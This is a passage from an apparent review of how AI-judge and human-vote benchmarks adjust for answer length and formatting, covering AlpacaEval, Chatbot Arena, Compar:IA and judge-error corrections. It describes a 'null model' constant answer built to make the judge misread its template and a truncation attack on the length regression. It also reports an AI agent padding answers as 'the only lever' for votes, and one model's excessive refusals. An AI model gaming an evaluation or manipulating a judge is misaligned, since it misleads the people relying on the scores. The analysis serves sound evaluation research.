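| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

The instruction changed the baseline model's raw score by 41 points and its controlled score by 10. Across the models tested, the spread between the three versions, relative to their average, fell from about 25% to 10%. The effect nearly disappeared for Mixtral, but asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raised its controlled score by five points, enough to match the standard June 2023 version of GPT-4.

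Some of the remaining effect may be legitimate, because a model that has to be brief may leave out something useful, and a fair score should then fall. The experiment changed content and length together, so it can't show how much of the remaining effect is bias.

The adjustment also changed the leaderboard, mostly in favour of commercial models with shorter answers. An open model from Contextual AI had a raw win rate of 33.2%, with answers averaging 2,521 characters, while Claude 3 Opus had 29.0%, with answers averaging 1,388 characters. After the adjustment, Claude 3 Opus led by 40.4% to 29.7%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained 20 places.

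Dubois and colleagues tested the new ranking against Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. The rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and the typical gap between a model's two ranks (the root mean square) fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The improvement is probably real, but a bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly too high to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance.

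Arena voters can be biased too. Dubois and colleagues call the votes a "silver standard" and expect some voters to focus on surface features. If the voters and the judge had overrated length equally, removing its effect from the judge's scores should have made the two rankings less alike. They became more alike instead, which suggests that length influenced AlpacaEval's ranking more than the arena's.

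### Simpler corrections and the truncation attack

Users of AlpacaEval had proposed two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate splits the instructions into those where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, computes a win rate in each group, and averages the two. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a number that depends on the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues tried several versions of the second correction and kept the best.

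| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Spread from instructions about length | Gain from truncation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Balancing gives both groups equal weight, however small one of them is. If a model's answer is shorter than the baseline's on only ten instructions, each of those verdicts is worth five points of the final score, compared with about an eighth of a point in the raw win rate.

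The last column of the table comes from an attack that exploits this kind of weakness. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut them to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate of the truncated set was 3.7%, which is appropriate for a model that answers almost nothing. But the very short answers almost always lose and the full-length ones win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well if all its answers were as long as the baseline's. The length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

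The defence is regularisation, a mild penalty on large values of *φ*. The regression then attributes poor results first to the model's strength, and only what is left over to length. This lowered the attacker's score to 12.2% and hardly changed the scores of ordinary models. But 12.2% is still more than three times the raw score, and length normalisation did better, with 7.3%.

The attack is useless for climbing the leaderboard, because every GPT-4 version on the list earned a controlled score of at least 30% with its unaltered answers. The weakness could matter more for a model that isn't trying to game the score but writes only a line or two when it lacks the knowledge to answer well. Those answers would be bad because of the missing knowledge, but the adjustment would treat part of their low score as an effect of length and correct for it.

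### The controlled direct effect

Dubois and colleagues took the idea from mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. A variable on one of these routes is a mediator. Here the cause is the choice of model, the outcome is the judge's verdict, and length is a mediator, because the model determines how long the answer is and the length then influences the judge. The controlled direct effect is the effect that the cause would have if someone held the mediator at a chosen value:

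$$\text{CDE}(\ell) = \mathbb{E}[Y(m,\ell)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(b,\ell)]$$

*Y*(*m*, *ℓ*) is the verdict that would result if model *m* wrote the answer and its length differed from the baseline answer's by *ℓ*. AlpacaEval sets *ℓ* to zero, which makes the second term the baseline's win rate against itself, or 50%. The controlled direct effect is therefore the controlled win rate minus 50 points. In the worked example, using the model instead of the baseline has a total effect of +5 points and a controlled direct effect of −10.

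Nobody observes *Y*(*m*, 0) for an answer twice as long as the baseline's, so the regression has to estimate it. The estimate is valid only under certain assumptions.

One condition is that no unmeasured factor affects both the model and the verdict. AlpacaEval largely meets it by design, since every model answers the same 805 instructions.

A condition that is harder to meet is that nothing outside the regression affects both length and the verdict. Suppose a model knows a lot about history and little about chemistry, so it writes long, good answers on history and short, poor ones on chemistry. *φ* will then include some of the effect of knowledge. The instruction term does not solve this, because it measures how hard an instruction is for the baseline, not how much the model under test knows about the subject.

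*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a paper on preference training, points out that the regression also needs at least some long and some short answers from a model to estimate how length affects its win rate. Epidemiologists call this the positivity assumption. AlpacaEval does not check it, and the paper suggests that a violation may have distorted some of the length-controlled scores it reports. The problem is likely to be worst for terse models. Falcon-7B-Instruct averaged 478 characters per answer against the baseline's 2,049, so its score at equal length is mostly extrapolation. The paper proposes prompting models whose answers vary too little in length to write longer or shorter ones.

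Finally, the adjustment depends on the regression formula having the right functional form. The formula gives each model a single length coefficient for all instructions, although an extra paragraph may improve an essay but worsen a reply to a yes-or-no question.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports the results of training Llama 3 8B to follow instructions about length and then varying the requested length. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. At the best length, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a commercial model of the time. A developer could therefore gain several points by tuning only length, even though the score is meant to be insensitive to it. The paper argues that many requests have no well-defined expected length, and that benchmarks should specify the desired length.

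### Is length a bad control?

Economists have a general objection to adjustments of this kind. They use the term "bad control" for a variable that is itself an outcome of the cause under study. The usual example is a study of education's effect on wages that compares graduates with non-graduates in the same occupation. Education raises wages partly by getting people into better-paid occupations, and the comparison removes that part of the benefit. It also makes the groups less alike in other ways, since a non-graduate who has reached a well-paid profession is probably unusually able.

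The length of an answer depends partly on the model that wrote it. A model that adds a missing step to a proof or a necessary warning to medical advice writes a longer answer because it is a better model. Holding length fixed removes some of the credit for that improvement. It can also compare a strong model's short answer to an easy question with a weak model's short answer to a hard one.

In the worked example, the fair score depends on what the length term of 0.61 reflects. The fair score is 40% if the term reflects only padding, 55% (the raw score) if it reflects only useful content, and 48% if it reflects half of each. The lengths and verdicts could be identical in all three cases, so a regression on these data alone cannot distinguish them. Doing so requires other data, such as a padding experiment on the same judge or human labels.

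Length control can be defended on the ground that Dubois and colleagues chose to estimate the direct effect at equal length, not the total effect. They state that the score rests on the simplifying assumption that one wants to compare models this way. Someone who asks which model makes better use of a given number of words has good reason to hold length fixed. The first half of the objection applies when people read the controlled win rate as an unbiased measure of overall quality, and a leaderboard encourages this reading. The second half, about unlike groups, applies in either case, because it concerns unmeasured factors that the direct-effect estimate assumes are absent.

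Hu and colleagues also reported length-controlled scores for the GPT-4 answers in their matched-length test. Set beside the human verdicts, two of these scores give an idea of the size of the problem:

| GPT-4's instructions | People, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

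The raw score is much closer than the controlled one to people's judgments of the ordinary comparisons. That alone does not count against length control, since people may overrate length too, and the controlled score is meant to describe equal lengths. Measured against the last column, which is a fairer comparison, the controlled score is about 6 points too high for the concise answers and about 10 points too low for the detailed ones. Both errors give the fuller answers too little credit, as the bad-control objection predicts. The evidence is thin, since it covers two instructions to one model, but it suggests that the regression removed some real quality along with the bias.

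Whether to use the raw or the controlled score therefore depends on the purpose. A company choosing a model for customers who read every word might prefer the raw score, which includes the effect of length, provided it trusts the judge's preferences. A developer comparing two training methods that produce answers of different lengths learns more from both scores. If the two scores rank the methods differently, the difference in length is probably the reason, and reading a sample of the answers would show whether the extra text is useful.

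### A constant answer that beat every model

Length control corrects for one known weakness of the judge. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed how much the score can still be gamed in other ways. They submitted a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the instruction. A person would give it a win rate of zero.

Their first texts described themselves as accurate, relevant and complete, and won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers then wrote a text that made the judge misread the template containing the instruction and the two answers, so that it misidentified what to compare. After some automated tuning, this text, given unchanged as the answer to every instruction, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The best result AlpacaEval's maintainers had verified at that point was 57.5%. The tuning did not use any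 of the 805 instructions, so keeping them secret would not have prevented the attack. Similar texts scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

The length adjustment raised the constant text's win rate by almost ten points, from a raw 76.9%, because the text was short. This kind of regression corrects the judge's verdicts only for the features in its formula, and the formula had no term for answers that interfere with the judge.

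This failure differs from length bias because the null model was a deliberate attack, while developers who train on a biased score may end up with padded answers unintentionally. Anyone who opened the file of answers would have seen the same irrelevant text 805 times. Zheng, Pang and colleagues describe their experiments as mainly a proof of concept, but warn that a cheat could use a language model to write versions that are harder to notice.

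### AlpacaEval and its method in 2026

Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software company's guide to the benchmark, calls the leaderboard stale as of October 2026 and dates its last update to 27 December 2024. The null model has the highest score in the results file.

Several of the genuine entries just below it are versions or combinations of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model that outside developers had trained further. Their controlled win rates are between 75% and 79%, while GPT-4o, a far larger commercial model, had 57.5% in July 2024. This gap is hard to reconcile with the models' general abilities, although the maintainers had not verified the Gemma results and a small model can do well on simple instructions. The gap looks like the effect Goodhart's law predicts. The 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena dates from early 2024, before developers had time to optimise for the controlled score,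 so it doesn't show how well the score tracked human preferences afterwards.

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open language models, includes a partly humorous appendix on whether AlpacaEval is useful. The developers dislike the style of models that score well on it and call the benchmark an imperfect signal of performance. They still say they are "incentivized to maximize the benchmark", because a smaller laboratory needs the attention that a high score brings and few other tests cover ordinary chat. They replaced the judge with GPT-4.1, which they considered more reliable and which cut the cost by about 90%. Klu points out that scores from the new judge are not comparable with those on the old leaderboard.

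Researchers still use AlpacaEval to compare training methods. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports raw and controlled win rates, but on only the first 200 instructions, to save money. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), Tsai, Nanda and colleagues used AlpacaEval to evaluate a training method in experiments from 2024. Three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, above the rate for Llama 3.1 70B.

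Tsai and colleagues are cautious about this result. An earlier method had also lifted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above the larger version on AlpacaEval, so they do not take this as proof of a better algorithm. GPT-4o was also both the teacher in training and the judge in the test, and judges tend to favour models trained on data from a related model, a bias that length control does not correct. They add that the strong correlation with Chatbot Arena applies to the default judge and baseline, neither of which they used.

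The regression has outlasted the AlpacaEval leaderboard. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to human votes in Chatbot Arena, and version 2 of Arena-Hard includes length as a feature in its Bradley–Terry model. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used this adjustment to check a method for training models without making their answers needlessly long. The trained model's score on hard prompts fell from 20.4 to 17.3 after adjusting for length, but it was still higher than the scores of models trained with two other length-control methods.

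The method also works when the judge gives scores instead of pairwise verdicts. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025), which studies how to make models write to a requested length, fits an ordinary linear regression of the judge's score on the model, the generation method and the text length, then removes the length component.

In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), the length-controlled win rate differed from the raw one by only one or two points. A translation's length depends largely on the original text, which presumably leaves little for the adjustment to correct. According to the paper, a controlled comparison needs about 400 test items, and the paper uses the raw win rate instead when it reports each translation direction separately.

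## Human votes in chatbot arenas, before and after adjustment for style

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, far higher than people who follow the field expected. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compares its answers with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had ranked lower than users' experience suggested. GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks, and Claude refused too many requests. Refusing a reasonable request is a fault, so people may have voted for GPT-4o-mini because of Claude's refusals rather than GPT-4o-mini's layout.

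In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, tried to separate style from substance by adding measures of style to the regression that turns votes into ratings.

### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

To the gap between the two models' ratings, *ξ_A* − *ξ_B*, style control adds a term for each style feature *f*:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, z_f\Big)$$

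LMSYS used four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. For each feature *f*, *z_f* is the relative difference (*f_A* − *f_B*)/(*f_A* + *f_B*), rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. Before rescaling, a gap of 20 tokens gives a relative difference of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The regression therefore treats the first pair as nearly equal in length.

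The coefficient *γ_f* is the change in the log odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature, when the ratings and the other features are equal. LMSYS estimated 0.249 for length. A one-standard-deviation increase in length therefore multiplies the odds by *e*^0.249, or 1.28, which gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning between two equally rated models. The style-controlled ranking uses only the ratings *ξ*, so it estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

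Suppose model A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than model B's, and A wins 57% of the votes against B. On the usual rating scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, A leads by about 49 points before the adjustment. Length accounts for about 43 of those points, so the adjusted lead is 6 points, and A's expected share of the votes at equal length is 51%.

LMSYS adapted AlpacaEval's length control for the arena, but the arena's regression estimates one length coefficient from all the models' battles, so it can also account for padding that a model adds to every answer. This requires assuming that a given relative difference in length matters equally for every model and every question.

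With all four features in the regression, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. How far a model moves depends on its own style as well as on the coefficients. Length had by far the largest coefficient, yet controlling for length alone lowered GPT-4o-mini only to 8th, while controlling for formatting alone lowered it to 11th.

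### From an option to the default view

The adjusted ranking was at first a supplement to the raw one. An early 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, shows it in a second column beside the raw ranking. A preview version of Grok 3 ranked first in one column and third in the other.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and to five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, because recent models had become more emotionally expressive. The same month, the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it entered was customised to appeal to human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The style-controlled ranking has been the default view since May 2025 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, *RSI Arena*, 2026).

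The site, now called Arena, publishes leaderboards with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it made the unadjusted ranking the default for search in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

In May 2026 Arena used the same method to adjust for two other influences on votes, adding a term to the regression for each. It had begun turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Few people would object to adjusting for position, since an answer's place on the screen can't make it better. Length and formatting are harder to deal with because they sometimes improve an answer.

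### The same regression on new votes

*RSI Arena* offers a check on the 2024 coefficients with different models and voters. In autumn 2026, ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model. Visitors to a conference and to a public website then compared the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant had written which. Each agent received the votes on its own assistant and trained it for up to three more days before a second round of voting. Huang and colleagues fitted Arena's formula, with the same four features, to 795 votes from the first round and 1,096 from the second. The table shows their estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

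| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

Chatbot Arena's length coefficient of 0.249 lies inside both intervals, though only just in the second round. The new coefficient for length more than doubles between rounds and the one for bold drops to zero, but with so few votes, chance could account for either change.

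The totals are much steadier. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features has an advantage of 0.68 in the first round and 0.73 in the second, so between equally rated models it would win about two votes in three in both rounds. The 2024 coefficients add up to only 0.32, which would win 58% of votes. The assistants may explain part of this difference. One assistant in the first round had a median answer of 61 tokens, so one standard deviation in length was probably a bigger gap than in Chatbot Arena, and very short answers are often incomplete.

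### Why coefficients shrink when features enter together

Long answers tend to have more lists, headers and bold text, so these features compete for the same votes in the regression. For two standardised features with a correlation of *ρ*, the coefficient that the first gets when it is fitted alone is roughly

$$\gamma_1^{\text{alone}} \approx \gamma_1 + \rho\,\gamma_2$$

where *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are the coefficients from fitting both together. Suppose bold and headers each have a joint coefficient of 0.10 and correlate at 0.6. Fitted alone, each gets 0.16, because answers with more bold also tend to have more headers, and bold receives credit for both. An answer that is one standard deviation ahead on both has an advantage of 0.20. Adding the two separate estimates would give 0.32 and count the shared part twice.

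The formula also explains why a weak feature's coefficient shrinks more than a strong one's when the regression includes both. In LMSYS's data, the coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 after length was added, while the coefficient for length fell only from 0.267 to 0.249 after formatting was added. Most of the apparent effect of lists came from their association with length.

If two features nearly always occur together, the regression can estimate their separate effects only from the few battles in which they differ. A handful of votes can then raise one estimate and lower the other while barely changing their combined effect, which is probably what happened to length and bold in *RSI Arena*. This does little harm to the ranking if the models also use the features together, but it makes a claim such as "voters reward bold text" much less reliable.

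### A French government arena

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the largest of these analyses to go beyond length and formatting. It covers 137,293 French-language votes in which the user chose a winner, with 116 models in the main analyses. The votes come from Compar:IA, an arena that the French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened to the public in October 2024. Users can continue a conversation for several turns before voting. The researchers reconstructed the text visible at the moment of each vote, because the finished conversation would have included answers the voter had not yet seen.

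Besides length and five kinds of formatting, the study measured readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The simplest measure of variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog chased the cat" has four different words out of five, or 0.8. This ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words recur, so the study also calculated it within a moving window of 50 words and averaged the results. This average is almost unrelated to an answer's length.

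Zilinskas and colleagues report each coefficient as the percentage change in the odds of winning when a feature increases by one standard deviation. They use the plain difference between the two answers, while Arena uses the relative difference, so their numbers are not comparable with 0.249.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
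| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The last column comes from the 127,092 battles with every measurement available. On those battles, the coefficient for bold was +20.4% before length and language were added to the regression and +11.0% after, so the drop is not due to using fewer votes. The estimate for lists in the full model is too small to distinguish from zero.

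These associations are modest for a single vote. Between equally rated models, odds 11.0% higher mean winning 52.6% of the time, and odds 16.8% higher mean winning 53.9%. The full model also includes the simple word ratio, with a coefficient of −26.3%. Because this ratio falls as answers get longer, it probably absorbs much of the association between length and votes, so the results don't show that length matters half as much as vocabulary.

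Length also matters more among short answers. When the researchers split the battles by answer length, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones. This would be expected if short answers often leave something out, but it could also happen if voters are simply impressed by long answers and stop noticing differences in length beyond some point.

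Part of the raw association between style and votes exists because some models that win often also write in a particular style. When the regression leaves out a rating for each model, the coefficient for bold rises from +11.0% to +29.1%, and the coefficient for average sentence length rises from +2.3% to +23.7%.

Small style coefficients can still move a model many places in the ranking, because a model's style habits affect nearly all its answers. A model whose answers average one standard deviation more bold text than its rivals' gains about 18 rating points, and in a list of 116 models several rivals may be within 18 points of it. The full adjustment moved 36 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and Mistral Large fell 33, while GPT-5.3 rose 43 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose 34. The order stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of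 0.915 between the raw and fully adjusted rankings.

A single coefficient for each feature obscures large differences between tasks. Code blocks were associated with higher odds of winning in programming requests (+13.1%) and lower odds in writing requests (−6.1%). Bold text had a positive coefficient in all nine kinds of task except translation, where the estimate was uncertain. These figures are exploratory because the researchers sorted prompts into tasks by keyword and did not validate the sorting. If the figures are roughly right, an overall adjustment for code blocks lowers some answers' scores too little and others' too much.

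The coefficient for bold was also much smaller for votes cast after several turns (+3.1%) than for votes cast after a single turn (+15.8%). The coefficient for vocabulary variety fell only slightly, from +16.2% to +13.7%. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visual cues influence voters less once they have more evidence about the models. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different questions or reading habits.

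### Agreement with benchmarks that do not use votes

If style control removes a bias, we might expect the adjusted ranking to agree better with other measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven benchmarks that do not depend on human preference. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
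|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad ability) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
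| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation slightly in every row, and the full adjustment lowered it in every row but the last. These drops do not show that adjustment makes a ranking worse, because every interval for the change from raw to adjusted includes zero, and the seven rows are not independent tests, since many models appear in several of them. For the Epoch index, the change in correlation from adjusting for formatting plausibly lies between −0.079 and +0.054, so a large improvement is unlikely for these 38 models, but a small one is possible.

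The comparison also leaves out the models for which adjustment looks most sensible. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The adjusted order will seem more plausible to someone who already believes that GPT-5.3 is the stronger model, but neither model was among the 38 matched to the Epoch index. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both matched. Pro scores well above Flash on that index, yet it ranked below Flash both before the adjustment (15th against 5th) and after it (27th against 12th).

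*RSI Arena* provides similar evidence, though from only ten models. In the first round, progress on benchmarks correlated with the human ratings at 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. In the second round, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.30, both too low to distinguish from chance.

Benchmarks of this kind are an imperfect standard for open-ended answers because they mostly check whether a final answer or a program is correct, not whether an explanation is clear or suits the person who asked. An adjusted ranking could therefore measure the quality of everyday answers better without agreeing more closely with FrontierMath, but no one has shown that it does. Dubois and colleagues could check AlpacaEval's adjusted scores against human votes, but that check doesn't work when the votes themselves are in doubt.

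### Whether style caused the vote

Observed votes show which features of an answer correlate with winning when real people ask their own questions, which tests with edited answers cannot show. But they are poor evidence of what causes an answer to win. Suppose bold text correlates with 11% higher odds of winning. The same votes could have three explanations. Voters may be impressed by bold text that doesn't help them. They may find a bold answer easier to use, in which case the formatting is part of its quality. Or bold text may have no effect, and models may use it more in answers that make several distinct points.

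When LMSYS introduced style control, it gave an example of style being confounded with quality. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes a longer answer and often a more accurate one, so the method attributes to length an effect of the reasoning. Arena gives a similar caveat about sentiment, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

Including a rating for each model does not solve this, because a model may still write longer answers on subjects it knows well. Zilinskas and colleagues found that models with higher raw ratings use more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60, of which 0.46 remained after style control. Such a correlation would arise if formatting sways voters, but also if better models organise their answers well.

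*SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena inside Scale AI's own chat application, whose regression includes how long each answer took to load. Slower answers won more often, although hardly anyone wants to wait longer. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, or that some unmeasured factor explains the pattern. When the company controlled for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from 2nd to 7th. If the extra thinking had improved the answers, this would be another case of the bad-control problem, because the adjustment would remove that improvement along with the effect of the delay.

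An experiment could test whether formatting itself changes votes. The arena would randomly show voters either an answer with headings and bold text or the same words in plain paragraphs. Any difference in votes would then be due to the formatting. In 2024, LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials, and in September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues still recommended such an experiment. The closest study so far is Soumik's small comparison of formatted and plain answers, which had only two human raters.

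Even a clear effect of formatting on votes would not show whether the formatting helped readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies of learning materials, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved on average how much people remembered and could apply. Comparing two chatbot answers differs from studying a lesson, but the finding suggests that formatting is not merely decorative. An arena could test what readers understood as well as asking which answer they liked.

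### The case for adjusting by default

Scale AI adjusts its main ranking for style because it wants to measure preferences about what models can do, and regards differences in presentation as a distraction. In its data, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Some formatting differences arose because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently return formatted text through the interface Scale AI used. Developers can often fix such a problem with a line of instructions, so it would be unfair to count it against the models' abilities.

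The result still depends on which features one adjusts for. Controlling for formatting alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th place, but also controlling for length and loading time left it in 9th.

A better argument for adjustment is that it changes developers' incentives, which holds even if the adjusted ranking is no more accurate. If developers compete on raw votes, a model that adds headings and length to every answer gains rating points whether or not readers benefit. In *RSI Arena*, one of the AI agents studied the votes on its assistant, concluded that length was "the only lever", and changed its instructions and training data to encourage longer answers. Subtracting the average benefit of length from the ranking reduces the reward for such changes. It does not address the private testing and selective reporting of scores that *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes.

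Style control does not remove all the reward for longer answers, and perhaps should not. The assistant that wrote 61-token answers in the first round wrote a median of 508 tokens in the second. Its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below the reference model to 35 below, though its benchmark results barely improved. People may have preferred the fuller answers because the short ones were inadequate, or the regression may have removed too little of the effect of length. Across the ten first-round assistants, the correlation between median answer length and rating was 0.78 before style control and 0.72 after it.

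Developers can also target features that the formula omits. The four features in Arena's original adjustment don't include vocabulary variety, which had a larger coefficient than bold or length in the Compar:IA study. It could be added, but varied vocabulary may reflect precise technical terms, and few people would want a ranking that takes away credit for those. Whether a feature counts as style or substance can't be determined from the votes, so someone has to decide for each one.

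Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, with a statement of what the adjustment removes. Compar:IA and Arena nearly do this, since both show the adjusted text ranking by default and make the raw one available. The default still matters because many readers will look no further. An arena that wants to discourage padding can reasonably put the adjusted ranking first, as long as it doesn't present that ranking as more accurate. A buyer who saw GPT-5.3 listed 47th in one ranking and 1st in the other would at least know to read some of its answers before choosing.

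## Correcting an AI judge's scores with a smaller sample of trusted labels

Regression alone can't show how much of their advantage longer answers deserve, so an evaluator also needs some judgements that are better than the AI judge's. In several statistical methods, the judge cheaply scores every answer, and a more expensive source, such as a panel of experts, labels a small random sample of the same answers. Most papers call these trusted labels "gold" or "oracle" labels. The evaluator uses the sample to estimate how the judge errs, then corrects the judge's average score for those errors.

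Suppose a company has 5,000 answers from a system and can afford expert labels for 200 of them. If the experts rate 60% of the sample as good, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The judge's average over all 5,000 has a margin of about one point, but it may be biased. The aim is an unbiased estimate with a smaller margin of error than the labels alone allow.

### A judge that is lenient towards padding

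Take an invented judge that passes or fails each answer. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. System A writes concise answers, and 70% of them are good. On A's answers the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. System B pads its answers, and only 60% of them are good. The padding impresses the judge, so its sensitivity on B's answers is 0.95 and its specificity only 0.60. The shares that pass are

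$$\text{A: } 0.7\times0.80+0.3\times0.10=0.59 \qquad \text{B: } 0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.40=0.73$$

A is ten points better than B, but the judge puts B 14 points ahead. Judging a million answers would make the two scores more precise, but B would still lead by about 14 points.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests, because the share of people who test positive is not the share who are ill. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* in 1978. Let *θ* be the true share of good answers, *p* the share that pass, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. The sums above have the form *p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀), and solving for *θ* gives

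$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed this correction for AI judges. Its confidence intervals account for random variation in both the judged answers and the labelled sample, which is used to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁.

An evaluator comparing two systems has to decide whether to estimate the judge's error rates once for both systems or separately for each. Averaging the rates for systems A and B gives a sensitivity of 0.875 and a specificity of 0.75.

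| | System A | System B | A's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| Judge's pass rate | 59% | 73% | −14 |
| Corrected with averaged error rates | 54% | 77% | −22 |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 70% | 60% | +10 |

The averaged correction makes the comparison worse. It applies the same increasing formula to both pass rates, so it cannot change their order, and it widens the gap between them by dividing it by 0.625. This divisor, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often, so the formula magnifies any mistake in the error rates more when the judge is weaker.

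Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. When another model, Mistral Large, judged the answers, Gemma scored 12.7 points behind Qwen. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded the true difference. The judge's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

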